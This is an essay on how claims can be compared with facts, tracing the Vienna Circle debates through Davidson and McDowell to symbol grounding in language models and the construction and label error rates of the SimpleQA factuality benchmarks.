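Schlick still had to explain how statements can be compared with facts. He couldn't use written records for this, since he had accepted that people can misremember, misprint or invent them. He turned instead to what an observer affirms at the moment of observation, such as "here now blue" or "here two black points coincide", and called these *Konstatierungen*, or affirmations.

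Schlick thought that affirmations are certain because of how words like "here" and "now" work. Someone can understand the sentence "the cathedral has two spires" without knowing whether it is true. But "here now blue" means something definite only while the speaker is attending to what is in front of her, so she can't understand it without learning at the same time that it is true. He compared it to a sentence that is true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which nobody can fully understand and still doubt.

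An affirmation is certain, but it lasts only as long as the experience, so nobody can use it as a foundation. If Schlick writes down that he perceived blue on a certain day in April 1934, he has produced an ordinary protocol statement, which may be false. Schlick accepted this and moved affirmations to the end of the process. Scientists derive a prediction from a theory, make an observation, and see at that moment whether the prediction holds.

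He had worked out most of this procedure before the Circle existed. Lewis sets out the version in his *General Theory of Knowledge*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Take the claim to be tested.
2. Combine it with definitions and with other claims already accepted, and derive a further claim.
3. Repeat this until the result is a prediction that someone at a certain place and time, under certain conditions, will observe a certain thing.
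4. Go there at that time and make a judgement about what is there.
5. If this judgement is the same as the prediction, the prediction is verified, and the original claim gains support.

Schlick's example from 1910 was the discovery of Neptune. Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Leverrier suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and he used Newton's laws to work out where that planet must be. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed the telescope of the Berlin observatory at that part of the sky and found the planet. According to Schlick, Galle's judgement at the telescope verified Leverrier's claim because it was identical with the prediction.

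Neurath could have accepted every step of this, because Schlick's own account of verification ends by comparing two judgements, Leverrier's and Galle's, rather than comparing a judgement with the planet. But the way Galle reached his judgement favours Schlick. Lewis quotes Schlick's remark that the two judgements arrive at the same fact by "two entirely different paths". If Galle had copied the position from Leverrier's letter, the judgements would have matched, but nobody would have learned anything about the sky. The match is valuable only because Galle looked and might have found nothing there.

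### How certain an observation has to be

Neurath condemned affirmations as metaphysics. Carnap questioned how anyone could translate them into the public language of physics, in which scientists state their results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, Schlick answered that affirmations are investigators' replies when asked what they are experiencing during an experiment. Translation into physical language makes them open to doubt, but the translated sentences still get some support from them.

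Schlick faced a deeper difficulty because he wanted an affirmation to be both a statement and an experience. If "here now blue" is a statement, it can be false, because the speaker may call a greenish colour blue when she is tired or has learned the word badly. If it is only an experience, it can't be false, but it also can't agree with or contradict a prediction. Lewis notes that several scholars think the debate would have gone differently, or not happened at all, if Schlick had said clearly that he meant perceptions.

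Schlick probably didn't need certainty. In his earlier book he had accepted that experiences are fleeting and that comparing them always carries some risk of error, though a harmless one in practice. That seems right, since Galle could have been mistaken, but his report was still excellent evidence of a new planet, and other astronomers could look for themselves.

Schlick and Neurath also disagreed about how much weight observers should give their own observations. Schlick imagined every book and teacher agreeing with one another and contradicting what he had observed. He said he would keep his observations, regard the others as dreamers or as people living in a different world, and exclaim "What I see, I see!" Neurath thought it was just a historical accident that people give up their own protocols less readily than other people's.

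Neither seems quite right. A traveller who counts one spire where every guidebook gives two should count again and check that she is at the right cathedral. If a second count from another side still gives one, she shouldn't give much weight to the number of guidebooks, especially if they all copied the first. Her count deserves trust because she stood there and counted carefully, and a stranger who had done the same would deserve as much.

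### Carnap's two operations

Carnap, in *Truth and Confirmation*, took a position between the two. He had learned from the logician Alfred Tarski how to define truth without contradiction, and he used the definition to separate truth from confirmation, which he thought his colleagues had confused. A statement is true or false once and for all, whereas people confirm it to a greater or lesser degree at a particular time.

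Carnap's example is "the substance in this vessel is alcohol". To say that this sentence is true is to assert only that the substance is alcohol, not that somebody *knows* it is. Neurath and others wanted to drop the word "true" because nobody can ever be completely certain that a statement about the physical world is true. Carnap replied that nobody can be completely certain that a liquid is alcohol either, so by the same reasoning we would have to drop "alcohol" and every other word for a physical thing. A word is useful in science if observations can support its application to some degree. Any test that supports "this is alcohol" supports "it is true that this is alcohol" to the same degree.

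Carnap then divided the testing of a statement into two operations. In the first, a person confronts the statement with an observation. For example, he looks at his desk, sees a key and accepts the sentence "there is a key on my desk". In the second, he confronts the statement with those he has already accepted, and if they conflict, he gives up either the new statement or an accepted one. The second operation is Neurath's sorting machine. Carnap considered it useful but secondary, because its main effect is to remove statements that don't fit. He thought there would be no confirmation at all without the first operation.

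Carnap preferred "confronting" to "comparing" for two reasons. Comparing two things usually means checking whether they share some property, such as colour or size, but a sentence about a key needn't resemble a key. Confronting the sentence with reality means checking whether it fits what is there. The word "comparison" can also lead people to think that reality is already divided into facts, whatever language they use to describe it. Carnap thought that the answer to a question about reality depends partly on the concepts used to ask it. For instance, modern physics has sentences about wave functions that have no counterpart in classical physics, so a classical physicist couldn't have asked whether they were true.

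Carnap accepted Schlick's point that testing has to include looking, and Neurath's point that nobody looks without a language and earlier beliefs. But he also assumed that seeing a key gives someone a reason to accept the sentence about the key, an assumption Donald Davidson denied half a century later.

### Only a belief can support a belief

In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1986), Davidson argued about beliefs where the Vienna Circle had argued about sentences. His argument goes roughly like this:

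1. A reason for a belief has to support it logically, either by implying it or by making it more probable.
2. Only something that is itself true or false, such as a belief, can imply another belief or make it more probable.
3. A sensation is an event in a person's mind or body, and is neither true nor false.
4. So a sensation can cause a belief, but it can't be a reason for it.
5. If someone notices the sensation and reasons from the fact that she has it, her reason is her belief that she has it, which is another belief.
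6. So only a belief can be a reason for a belief.

Seeing the cathedral causes the traveller to believe that it has two spires. A blow to the head might cause a man to believe that he is Napoleon. Since both beliefs have causes, having a cause can't be what makes a belief reasonable. She might answer that her eyes are reliable and a blow to the head is not, but on Davidson's view that answer is another belief, and her belief about her eyes is what justifies her belief about the spires.

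Davidson had a second reason for not placing sensations between our beliefs and the world. If sensations merely cause beliefs, they don't justify them. If they instead convey information, that information could be false, and we couldn't vouch for it, much as nobody can vouch for Kant's unknown witness.

A sceptic could agree with all of this, but Davidson also thought that most of our beliefs must be true. He asked how a linguist could learn the language of a village where nobody speaks a language she knows. Suppose the villagers say a certain sentence whenever snow begins to fall. She will conclude that it means "it's snowing". She would have no grounds for concluding instead that it means "the sun is shining" and that the villagers are wrong every time, because what they mean depends on what regularly leads them to speak.

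Davidson thought that this was more than a practical limit on linguists. He argued that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever normally causes it, so a person couldn't have beliefs about snow if snow had no part in causing them. It follows that nobody can be wrong about nearly everything. To be wrong about the height of Mont Blanc, for example, someone must have enough true beliefs about mountains and metres for the mistake to be about a mountain's height. If most beliefs are true, a belief's fit with the rest is evidence for it. Davidson therefore agreed with Neurath about how we justify beliefs, without saying that truth is only coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his position as the view that coherence is a good sign that a belief corresponds to the facts, and that we can know that it does.

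One objection is that the linguist could share the villagers' mistakes. Davidson replied that even an interpreter who knew everything about the world, and had to understand the villagers by the same method, would find them mostly right. Critics have doubted whether an imaginary interpreter can establish anything about our actual beliefs. Davidson's reasoning also implies that if someone's brain had been connected to a computer since birth, most of that person's beliefs would be true, but they would be about states of the computer. This does little to reassure a sceptic who worries that she might be in that position.

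The argument also does little to help check any particular claim. It is most convincing for beliefs about snow or tables, because snow and tables regularly cause those beliefs, and much less convincing for beliefs about a height to the nearest centimetre. Even if most of what people believe is true, an evaluator still has to find out which of her labels are false.

### Whether an experience can be a reason

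John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), agreed with Davidson that a mere cause can't justify a belief. He gave the example of a tornado dropping someone in a place from which she has been banished. She has an excuse for being there but no right to be there. McDowell thought that if the world affects our beliefs only by causing them, it likewise excuses them without justifying them. He doubted that beliefs connected to the world so loosely could be about it at all.

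McDowell therefore rejected the third step. Davidson had treated experience as raw sensation, which is neither true nor false. McDowell held that experience already involves concepts. It looks to the traveller *as if the cathedral has two spires*, and it either has two spires or it doesn't. She doesn't first receive a patch of grey and then form an opinion about it. Her experience can support the belief that the cathedral has two spires because it has the same content. Experience still differs from belief, because people can decline to believe what they seem to see. In a well-known illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them.

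McDowell holds that, when nothing goes wrong, the traveller takes in the fact that the cathedral has two spires. Her reason for the belief is then a fact about the cathedral, not merely an event inside her.

Hannah Ginsborg argues in *Reasons for Belief* (2006) that McDowell and Davidson are using "reason" in two senses. Suppose someone believes it rained in the night. We could give the wet streets as her reason, since they are evidence of rain whether or not she has noticed them. Or we could give her *belief* that the streets are wet, which makes it reasonable for her to conclude that it rained. If she hasn't looked outside, the wet streets don't make her belief that it rained reasonable.

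Ginsborg accepts that an experience can be a reason in the way that the wet streets are. The fact that someone has an experience of two spires is good evidence that there are two. But she thinks Davidson meant what makes a belief reasonable from the thinker's own point of view, and that an experience can't do this unless the thinker accepts what it seems to show. For example, once someone has measured the two lines and found them equal, the fact that they still look unequal gives her no reason, from her own point of view, to believe that they are unequal.

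McDowell could reply that this case is unusual because she has learned to distrust how the lines look. When nothing counts against how things look, it seems natural to say that looking itself makes the belief reasonable, without any further belief about looking. Philosophers still disagree about this.

For the comparison argument, though, Ginsborg's distinction matters more than who is right. If Davidson's claim is only about what makes a belief reasonable from the believer's own point of view, it doesn't imply that we lack access to the facts. The wet streets can still be evidence of rain, and the spires can still lead the traveller to believe that there are two of them. Davidson never denied that the world causes our observations. Someone who accepts his claim can agree that Galle's judgement was good evidence because a planet caused it, and add that other people needed beliefs about Galle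 and his telescope before they could use that evidence.

### Through a telescope

Neurath's claim about sentences and Kant's claim about judgements both rest on the idea that we compare things only through our own thoughts. David examines the most general form of this idea, the claim that nobody can compare one thing with another, only a cognition of the first with a cognition of the second. He calls this claim "Can't Compare".

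Taken literally, this would make all comparison impossible. If the traveller can't compare two towers but only her cognitions of them, then by the same rule she can't compare those cognitions but only her cognitions of them, and so on without end. To stop the regress, a defender has to say that we can compare cognitions directly, but nothing else.

Neurath's position is especially awkward because he defined sentences as chains of ink marks or of vibrations in the air. To compare the guidebook's sentence with the one in his notebook, he has to look at both pages. If looking gives him access to ink, it is hard to see why it shouldn't give him access to stone. Somebody also has to hear the bell on his sorting machine. If hearing it gave access only to another sentence, that sentence would have to be checked too, which would require a second bell.

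David then accepts, for the sake of argument, the weaker claim that I can compare my thought about a thing with the thing itself only by having another thought about that thing. For instance, the traveller can compare the guidebook's claim with the cathedral only if she perceives the cathedral and thinks about what she perceives. But it doesn't follow that she is comparing the claim only with her own thought. A driver who can stop a car only by pressing the brake still stops the car. Likewise, forming a judgement about the cathedral may be how the traveller compares the claim with the cathedral.

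David shows only that she might succeed, and that her critics need a further reason for saying she can't. The point is easy to miss because "all our access to the world is through cognition" sounds so much like "we have access only to cognition". Inferring the second from the first is plainly wrong in the case of instruments, since Galle saw Neptune even though he could see it only through a telescope.

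Sometimes, however, an observer sees only the instrument. If Galle's lens had had a bright speck on it, he would have seen a point of light wherever he aimed the telescope, and his report would have been about the lens. But Neptune appeared in only one place, and by the following night it had moved slightly against the stars, as a planet does.

The comparison argument offers only the truism that we have to use our minds to find anything out. To conclude from this that we can compare a statement only with our cognitions, a critic needs the extra premise that our cognitions would be the same whatever their objects were like. A sceptic can claim that we can't rule this out, but that claim is about how reliable our senses are and doesn't follow from the truism.

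William Alston made a similar reply in *A Realist Conception of Truth* (1996), which defends the view that the truth of a statement depends on how things are and not on what anyone is justified in believing. He thought the argument assumed a disputed theory of perception. On his own theory, when someone looks at a cathedral, the cathedral itself appears to her. Its appearing is not a judgement, though she usually makes judgements about it at the same time. A critic who claims that the viewer is aware only of her own judgements has to show that this theory is wrong.

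He added that even if the critics were right about what we can find out, this wouldn't establish what truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to Hempel and Neurath. A claim may correspond to reality even if nobody can know that it does. This second reply protects the correspondence theory, but it wouldn't help an evaluator, who needs to find out which claims are true and so has to rely on the first reply.

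### What the observer doesn't choose

None of these replies restores the certainty that Schlick hoped for. The traveller can miscount. She also needs a concept of a spire, and she may have to decide whether a small turret over the crossing counts as one. If she and the guidebook's author decide this differently, they can give different numbers for the same building without either being mistaken. Carnap was right that the answer depends partly on the language of the question.

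But once she has decided what counts as a spire, she can't also decide how many there are. Even if she hopes for two and every guidebook has led her to expect two, she will most likely count one if she looks carefully at a cathedral with one spire. She couldn't have reached that count just by checking whether it fit her other beliefs.

Mercury was also straying slightly from its calculated path, and in 1859 Leverrier argued that an unknown planet or group of small bodies near the Sun was responsible. He used the same laws and kind of reasoning that had led him to Neptune, and he was by then the most celebrated astronomer in France. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault reported seeing a small black disc cross the Sun. Leverrier questioned him, believed him, and announced the discovery of a planet, which became known as Vulcan.

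Other astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, including during eclipses, when the Moon covers the Sun's glare. A few reported sightings, but nobody could confirm any. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity explained Mercury's motion without an extra planet. By then astronomers had largely stopped believing Lescarbault's report, as Neurath said scientists may do with any protocol. The report had fitted the best physics of its day well, but it lost credit mainly because so many people who expected to see Vulcan had looked and failed to find it.

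## Whether it matters that language models learn from human text

Leverrier used other people's observations to calculate where Neptune was, and Galle looked for it there with a telescope. Galle didn't need to know how Leverrier had arrived at the position to test it, because the telescope would have shown the planet in the same place even if Leverrier had guessed.

A language model that has learned only from text is at best in Leverrier's position, since it knows planets and mountains only through what people wrote about them. An evaluator with a telescope can still test its claims about a planet. Many critics conclude from the model's lack of direct contact that its claims are cut off from reality, but the model's access to a thing is separate from the access of whoever checks the model. If a model steered a camera around the summit of Mont Blanc and estimated the height from the pictures,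 an evaluator who had only a stored figure from 2017 could score the estimate only against that figure.

Most of the debate about language models and reality concerns the model's access. Some of it bears on evaluation anyway.

### Words defined by other words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols come to be about things and not just about other symbols. He called this the **symbol grounding problem**. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads her to more words she doesn't know, and she never finds out that one of them means "snow". According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a model that learns from text can work out which concepts are similar and how they combine, but the text doesn't contain the things those concepts are about.

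Cheng and Cotterell (2026) describe a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*. An octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchanging messages about a world it has never seen. Bender and Koller argue that it can't learn what the messages mean. Even if they are right, if the octopus sent one of the people the message "a storm is coming", she could still check whether it was true by looking at the horizon.

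In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad says that language models have no grounding and are "cheating", because they exploit an enormous store of text by people who do have it. He thinks people ground their first words by acting on things and learning from their mistakes. Once someone has grounded enough words, perhaps as few as a thousand, she can learn the rest from definitions. The words in a definition have to be grounded for her, but not for the teacher, dictionary or language model that supplies it. So even if models have no grounding, as Harnad holds, a model can give a mountaineer a claim that she understands and can check.

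### The human route and the model's route

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) formalized this kind of criticism in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent the Symbol Grounding Problem*. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them, but their definition of success requires only sets.

They begin with a set *W* of possible worlds, which are ways things might be. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. For example, "snow is white" is the set of worlds with white snow. One world, *w*\*, is the actual one, so a proposition *p* is true if *w*\* ∈ *p*.

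Suppose someone has a question, and call her situation *h*. On the human route, she reads what people have written and interprets it, which gives her a set of propositions, *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*). On the model's route, she writes a prompt and interprets the string of words the model produces, which gives her another set, *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*). A person does the interpreting on both routes because, on this view, the model's output is only a string until someone reads it as a claim.

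People also have a direct link to the world, called the experience relation, which the model lacks. Someone who isn't sure whether snow is white or grey can go outside and look.

The model's answer is sound if

*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

that is, if an idealised, well-informed person could have drawn every proposition in it from reliable content. Any proposition outside the human set is a hallucination. The authors' example is a question about what photosynthesis needs, for which the human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is sound, because an answer may leave things out. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" isn't. A refusal to answer is also sound, since the empty set is included in every set. An evaluator therefore can't rely on soundness alone, or a model that never answered anything would get full marks.

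### Four kinds of answer

An answer can be sound without being true, or true without being sound, because soundness depends on the human set and truth depends on *w*\*. Suppose someone questions a model in early 2020, while the surveyors are still withholding their latest measurement of Mont Blanc's height.

| Answer in early 2020 | In the human set? | True? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis needs light | Yes | Yes | Sound |
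| At its latest survey, Mont Blanc was 4,808.72 metres high | Yes | No | Sound |
| At its latest survey, Mont Blanc was 4,806.03 metres high | No | Yes | Hallucination |
| Photosynthesis needs soil | No | No | Hallucination |

The verdicts on photosynthesis are right, but those on Mont Blanc are reversed. A careful reader would have given the published figure, which is wrong, so a model that repeats it counts as sound. Floridi and colleagues accept this consequence, noting that if a sound answer is false, the falsehood must already have been in the human set.

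Nobody could have found 4,806.03 metres in a published source. A model might have guessed it by luck or made a real discovery, say by working out the depth of the snow from satellite images. The definition treats both as hallucinations, along with any figure the model made up. Someone would have to test the figure itself to tell them apart.

In the paper's own, less dramatic example of a true answer outside the set, a user asked the support chatbot of the payments firm Klarna how to write Python code and got a correct answer that had no basis in Klarna's customer-service material. The paper groups this with the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline lost a lawsuit over in 2024. A firm that wants its chatbot to stick to its job has reason to count both as failures, but anyone measuring how often a chatbot says false things has to count them separately.

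The authors use "hallucination" for statements that are *unwarranted*, meaning that the available evidence doesn't support them, though they may still be true. They call the human benchmark a "methodological choice" and describe it as a relative check, not a check against the world. They also say that their results don't depend on this choice. That seems right for their main conclusion, which is about what models lack, but an evaluator who used soundness to measure accuracy would misjudge both answers about Mont Blanc.

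Whether a claim is in the human set also depends on how idealised the human reader is. Leverrier used observations and laws that other astronomers could consult. If the idealised reader can reason as well as he did, Neptune was in the human set before anyone recognised it as a planet, but if she only looks things up, it wasn't. Making her a better reasoner means fewer discoveries are called hallucinations, but it also makes the set harder to use, because an evaluator would have to do the same reasoning to find out what is in it.

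The human set doesn't have to be consistent either, since the authors allow its sources to disagree. Two newspapers disagreed about Mont Blanc's loss of height in 2026. If both count as reliable, a model that reports either loss, or both, is sound.

An evaluator can do better than this by using the experience relation, which is already in the paper's diagram. The paper leaves this relation out of its definition of a hallucination, but the relation starts from people, and the evaluator is a person. The paper also proves that if both routes settle on the same single world, and the person's own experience singles out that world as the actual one, the model's output counts as knowledge. So the framework implies only that the model can't test its claims against the world itself, and gives no reason to think that people can't test them. Davidson would add that experience causes beliefs without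 justifying them, but that would apply just as much to a claim in a guidebook.

### What text carries

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raised Harnad's question again for language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of traditional symbols. In a later post about the paper, they argue that text "bears the world's imprint" because the people who write it live in the world. A model that learns from text is therefore causally connected to snow through people who have seen snow. Most people know about quarks and ancient cities in much the same indirect way.

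On their view, an internal state of the model is about snow only if it is causally connected to snow and training favoured it because it carries information about snow. They think this can happen in fine-tuning, when developers train a model further to give answers that people rate as helpful and accurate. More tentatively, they think learning to predict text is sometimes enough. The best evidence comes from a small model that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* how researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When the researchers changed that activity to alter one square, the model chose a move that was legal on the altered board.

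Floridi and colleagues reply that any such connection is parasitic on the connections that human writers made. Coelho Mollo and Millière more or less agree, calling the model's complete dependence on people a substantial difference from animals. The remaining dispute is whether a connection that depends on human writers is enough for the model's states to be *about* anything.

An evaluator can leave open whether a model understands what it says. In a comment under the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. He is right about thermometers, but people trust them because their readings depend on the temperature and can be checked against other thermometers. People can judge a model's answers in a similar way.

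The argument about fine-tuning does matter for evaluation, though. People who rate answers for accuracy reward those they *believe* to be accurate. If they share a mistaken belief, they train the model to repeat it, and an evaluator who gets her labels from the same people will mark it as correct.

### Cameras and instruments

Floridi and colleagues limit their analysis to models that answer from what they learned in training. Many systems now also search the web, run programs and keep an external memory, and developers train some robot models on images and movements together. Floridi and colleagues respond that search results, program outputs and camera images are all more content. In their view, a model that connects the word "Paris" with a photograph of Paris has connected one representation with another.

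Floridi and colleagues say the same about *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), which measured whether a model uses its surroundings to choose a word. The paper divided the probability the model gave to a word when the matching thing was in the scene by the probability it gave when something else was there. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over many words, shows how much the scene helps. They accept that the scene helped, but reply that it was itself a representation.

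This reply would also discount measurements read by people. Surveyors on Mont Blanc get the mountain's height from numbers on a receiver, so if an instrument's output is mere content when a model reads it, it is mere content when a surveyor reads it. Nobody experiences a height of 4,807.47 metres, so it doesn't help to answer, as the reply's proponents would, that people have rich bodily experience of the world and models don't. A climber on the summit feels cold and short of breath, and would feel just the same if the ice were half a metre thicker. The receiver's figure is good evidence because it depends on the ice, whether a person or a program reads it.

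A model that takes measurements may have much better grounds for its claims than one that only reads, but that doesn't mean anyone can check them better. An evaluator with no access to the instrument and no measurement of her own can only compare the model's figure with a stored one.

### Disputes about what words mean

Some results that sound like limits on what models can know are really about meaning. Cheng and Cotterell prove an upper limit on how often any system can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. If *M* is the intended meaning, *U* the utterance and *C* the context, then

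H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who knows only the words. The right side splits that uncertainty into the part that would remain even if she also knew the context and the part that the context would remove, and reading more text reduces neither part.

Suppose half the people who ask for "the height of Mont Blanc" want the height of the top of the ice and half want the height of the highest rock. Neither a person nor a model can guess correctly from those words alone more than half the time, however much they have read. This is a limit on understanding the question, and an evaluator can avoid it by asking for the height of the top of the ice.

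Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, defend the view that words in language models get their meaning from their role in inferences, without representing an external world. They also say that truth in these models is relative to the training data. That may describe what a model *treats* as true. But if it were a claim about whether the model's answers *are* true, Schlick's objection about fairy tales would apply again, because two models trained on different books could give different heights for Mont Blanc on the same day and both be right.

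### Fluency and truth

Mácha's objection in *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, is about truth itself. He argues that models produce falsehoods because of how they work. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, and a sentence can fit everything before it and still be false. Mácha therefore connects the design of language models with the coherence theory of truth. He thinks they fall short even of that theory's standard, because it requires claims to fit together and models only fit words together.

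He describes two problems. The first, which he calls the truth source problem, is that the training text doesn't reliably mark which sentences are true. For example, the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in print more often than the correction. The second, the truth representation problem, is that models have no place to store a claim as true or false, so a model that had read only true sentences could still recombine them into false ones. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which researchers corrected a model that had given the wrong capital for Namibia. The model then became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia, which is hard to explain if it stores each fact separately.

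The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that predicting the next word as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs about the world. Mácha replies that the most probable sentence need not be the true one, and the myth about the brain is an example. Still, a model might predict better if it kept track of which statements were true, because falsehoods aren't spread evenly through what people write.

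Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reply of this kind in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked about 2.1% of the reported events as certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice that. So a reader who notices one falsehood in an article has more reason to expect others there.

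The researchers then trained very small models on artificial text. Each item named a subject and an attribute, such as a country's capital, and then a second subject and attribute. In a proportion *ρ* of the items, both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that can tell from the first pair whether the item is truthful knows how confidently to predict the second. With very many possible attributes, this reduces its average prediction loss by

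−*ρ* log<sub>2</sub> *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *ρ*)

bits. That is one bit if half the items are truthful and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. The models first memorised the facts. Later they developed an internal pattern that separated true items from false ones, although nobody had labelled the items for them.

Training for prediction alone can therefore produce a distinction between true and false, which counts against Mácha's view that it cannot. It is less clear how well this carries over to full-sized models. Millière and Buckner describe tests of probes, simple programs trained to classify sentences as true or false from a model's internal activity. Some probes did worse than chance when researchers added negations to the sentences.

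In the artificial text, the "true" attribute was the one that appeared most often with its subject, so a model that had read the myth about the brain often enough would presumably class it as true. Ravfogel and colleagues offer an answer to the truth representation problem, but not to the truth source problem.

Neither problem prevents people from checking what a model says. Mácha's argument relies on such checks. He claims that falsehoods are everywhere in models' output, and nobody could know that without comparing the output with something more reliable. An evaluator can use his explanation to decide where to look for mistakes, such as in popular myths and combinations of facts that nobody has written down. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) similarly predicts that models that learn about the world from text will be weaker on precise quantities and perceptual detail than on abstract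 relations.

### Mistakes that the model and the labels share

Learning from human text does matter to evaluation when the model has learned from the same pages as the people who wrote the labels.

Suppose someone builds a benchmark of 1,000 questions and copies the answers from an encyclopedia that is wrong about 50 of them. A model that has memorised the encyclopedia scores 100%, although only 95% of its answers are true. A model that gives the true answer to every question scores 95%. The evaluator concludes that the first model is better, and grading more carefully against the same answers would only make her more confident.

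If a model's answer and the label used to check it come from the same text, their agreement is little evidence that either is correct. Giving the model a camera wouldn't necessarily help, because it could learn the same mistakes from image captions. The evaluator can't detect the problem from the scores.

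## How reference answers are made and how often they are wrong

An evaluator who worries that a model and its labels share mistakes needs to know who wrote the labels and what they had read. OpenAI's benchmark SimpleQA is a good example because its developers described every step, including where the answers came from. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents the benchmark, which has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

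### From a question to a stored answer

Annotators, or "AI trainers" as OpenAI calls them, wrote the questions and supplied an answer to each, with a link to a webpage that supported it. Each question had to have a single answer that wouldn't change over time. "How high is Mont Blanc?" would fail because the mountain's measured height changes. The rules forbade adding "as of 2023" because that would be contrived, but a trainer could ask what height the surveyors obtained in September 2015.

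The question also had to be hard, so the trainer read answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question if all four were right.

A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed, or if the second trainer thought it had several answers or an answer that might change. The trainers cited two to four pages in all, which had to come from at least two websites.

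To estimate how many flawed questions remained, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 questions chosen at random, and 944 of the new answers matched the stored ones. Among the 56 mismatches, the automatic grader was wrong in 15 and the third trainer in 13, sometimes from misreading a source. The other 28 questions had real flaws, so the team put the error rate at about 3%.

Many of the flawed questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Sometimes good sources disagreed. Wikipedia and history.com, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Other questions had two right answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

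In all these cases, someone reading the web could arrive at a different answer. If Wikipedia has a wrong date and other websites have copied it, all three trainers will probably give that date and the question will pass every check. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. The 3% therefore measures how often another careful reader would find fault with a question. The share of false labels could be higher because of copied errors, or lower because an ambiguous question can still have a correct label.

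### What the corrected version left out

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later reviewed the benchmark, reduced it to 1,000 questions, and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each step. The score is an F1, which here combines the share of all questions the model got right with the share it got right of those it attempted.

| Step | Questions left | F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
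|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, answers in words | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, answers in numbers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
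| Accept a range for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Most of the missing questions were removed for reasons unrelated to whether their answers were true. For example, the original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and the crawler step alone removed 809 questions. Only 145 were removed because their sources conflicted.

To find these conflicts, Haas and colleagues had several models search the web and compared the results with the pages the trainers had cited, so they were checking published text against other published text. If the answer was a number, they removed the question when any source differed from the stored answer by more than 5%. If it was a name or a date, they removed the question when the sources gave more than one answer, and corrected the label where they could.

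They removed 145 of the 1,218 questions that had reached this stage, or 12%, four times the original estimate of the error rate. Part of the gap arises because a disputed question may still have a correct label. The difficulty of judging questions without a clear standard probably contributed too.

The team had no independent measure of how hard a question was, so whenever it had to choose between questions in the earlier steps, it preferred those on which three leading models had all been marked wrong. But a model that answers correctly will also be marked wrong if the label is false.

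This effect can be large. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a pool of questions are false, and that a model gives the true answer to 80% of the questions. If someone keeps only the questions where the model's answer differs from the label, she keeps a fifth of the true labels. She also keeps all the false ones, unless the model happens to share the mistake. The share of false labels is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.21,

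so a search for hard questions has turned an error rate of 5% into one of 21%.

Accepting a range of numbers raised the model's score by almost two points without removing any questions. The original grader had rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the stored answer was 2,111,578. The new grader accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, although the question asks for the "exact number". It also accepts 103 kilometres as the length of a 1989 cycle race whose stored length is 105, so the model gets the point even though its answer and the label can't both be right. Ranges make the score depend less on small label errors, but they also make the claim being tested vaguer.

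Haas and colleagues report that models answer nearly every question correctly when they can search the web, and they recommend the benchmark only for testing what a model remembers. The near-perfect scores show that the labels agree with the web, as expected, since models with web search helped decide which questions to keep. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) goes further in its own memory test by requiring Wikipedia to support every answer, because the test is meant to measure whether a model recalls what it probably read in training.

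A dataset can also keep every answer when its sources conflict. *Blind Men and the Elephant* stores both 50 million and 20 million as answers to how many people died in the 1918 influenza pandemic according to historical accounts. At most one figure can be correct, but the dataset's preferred answer is that the accounts conflict, which is a true statement about the accounts.

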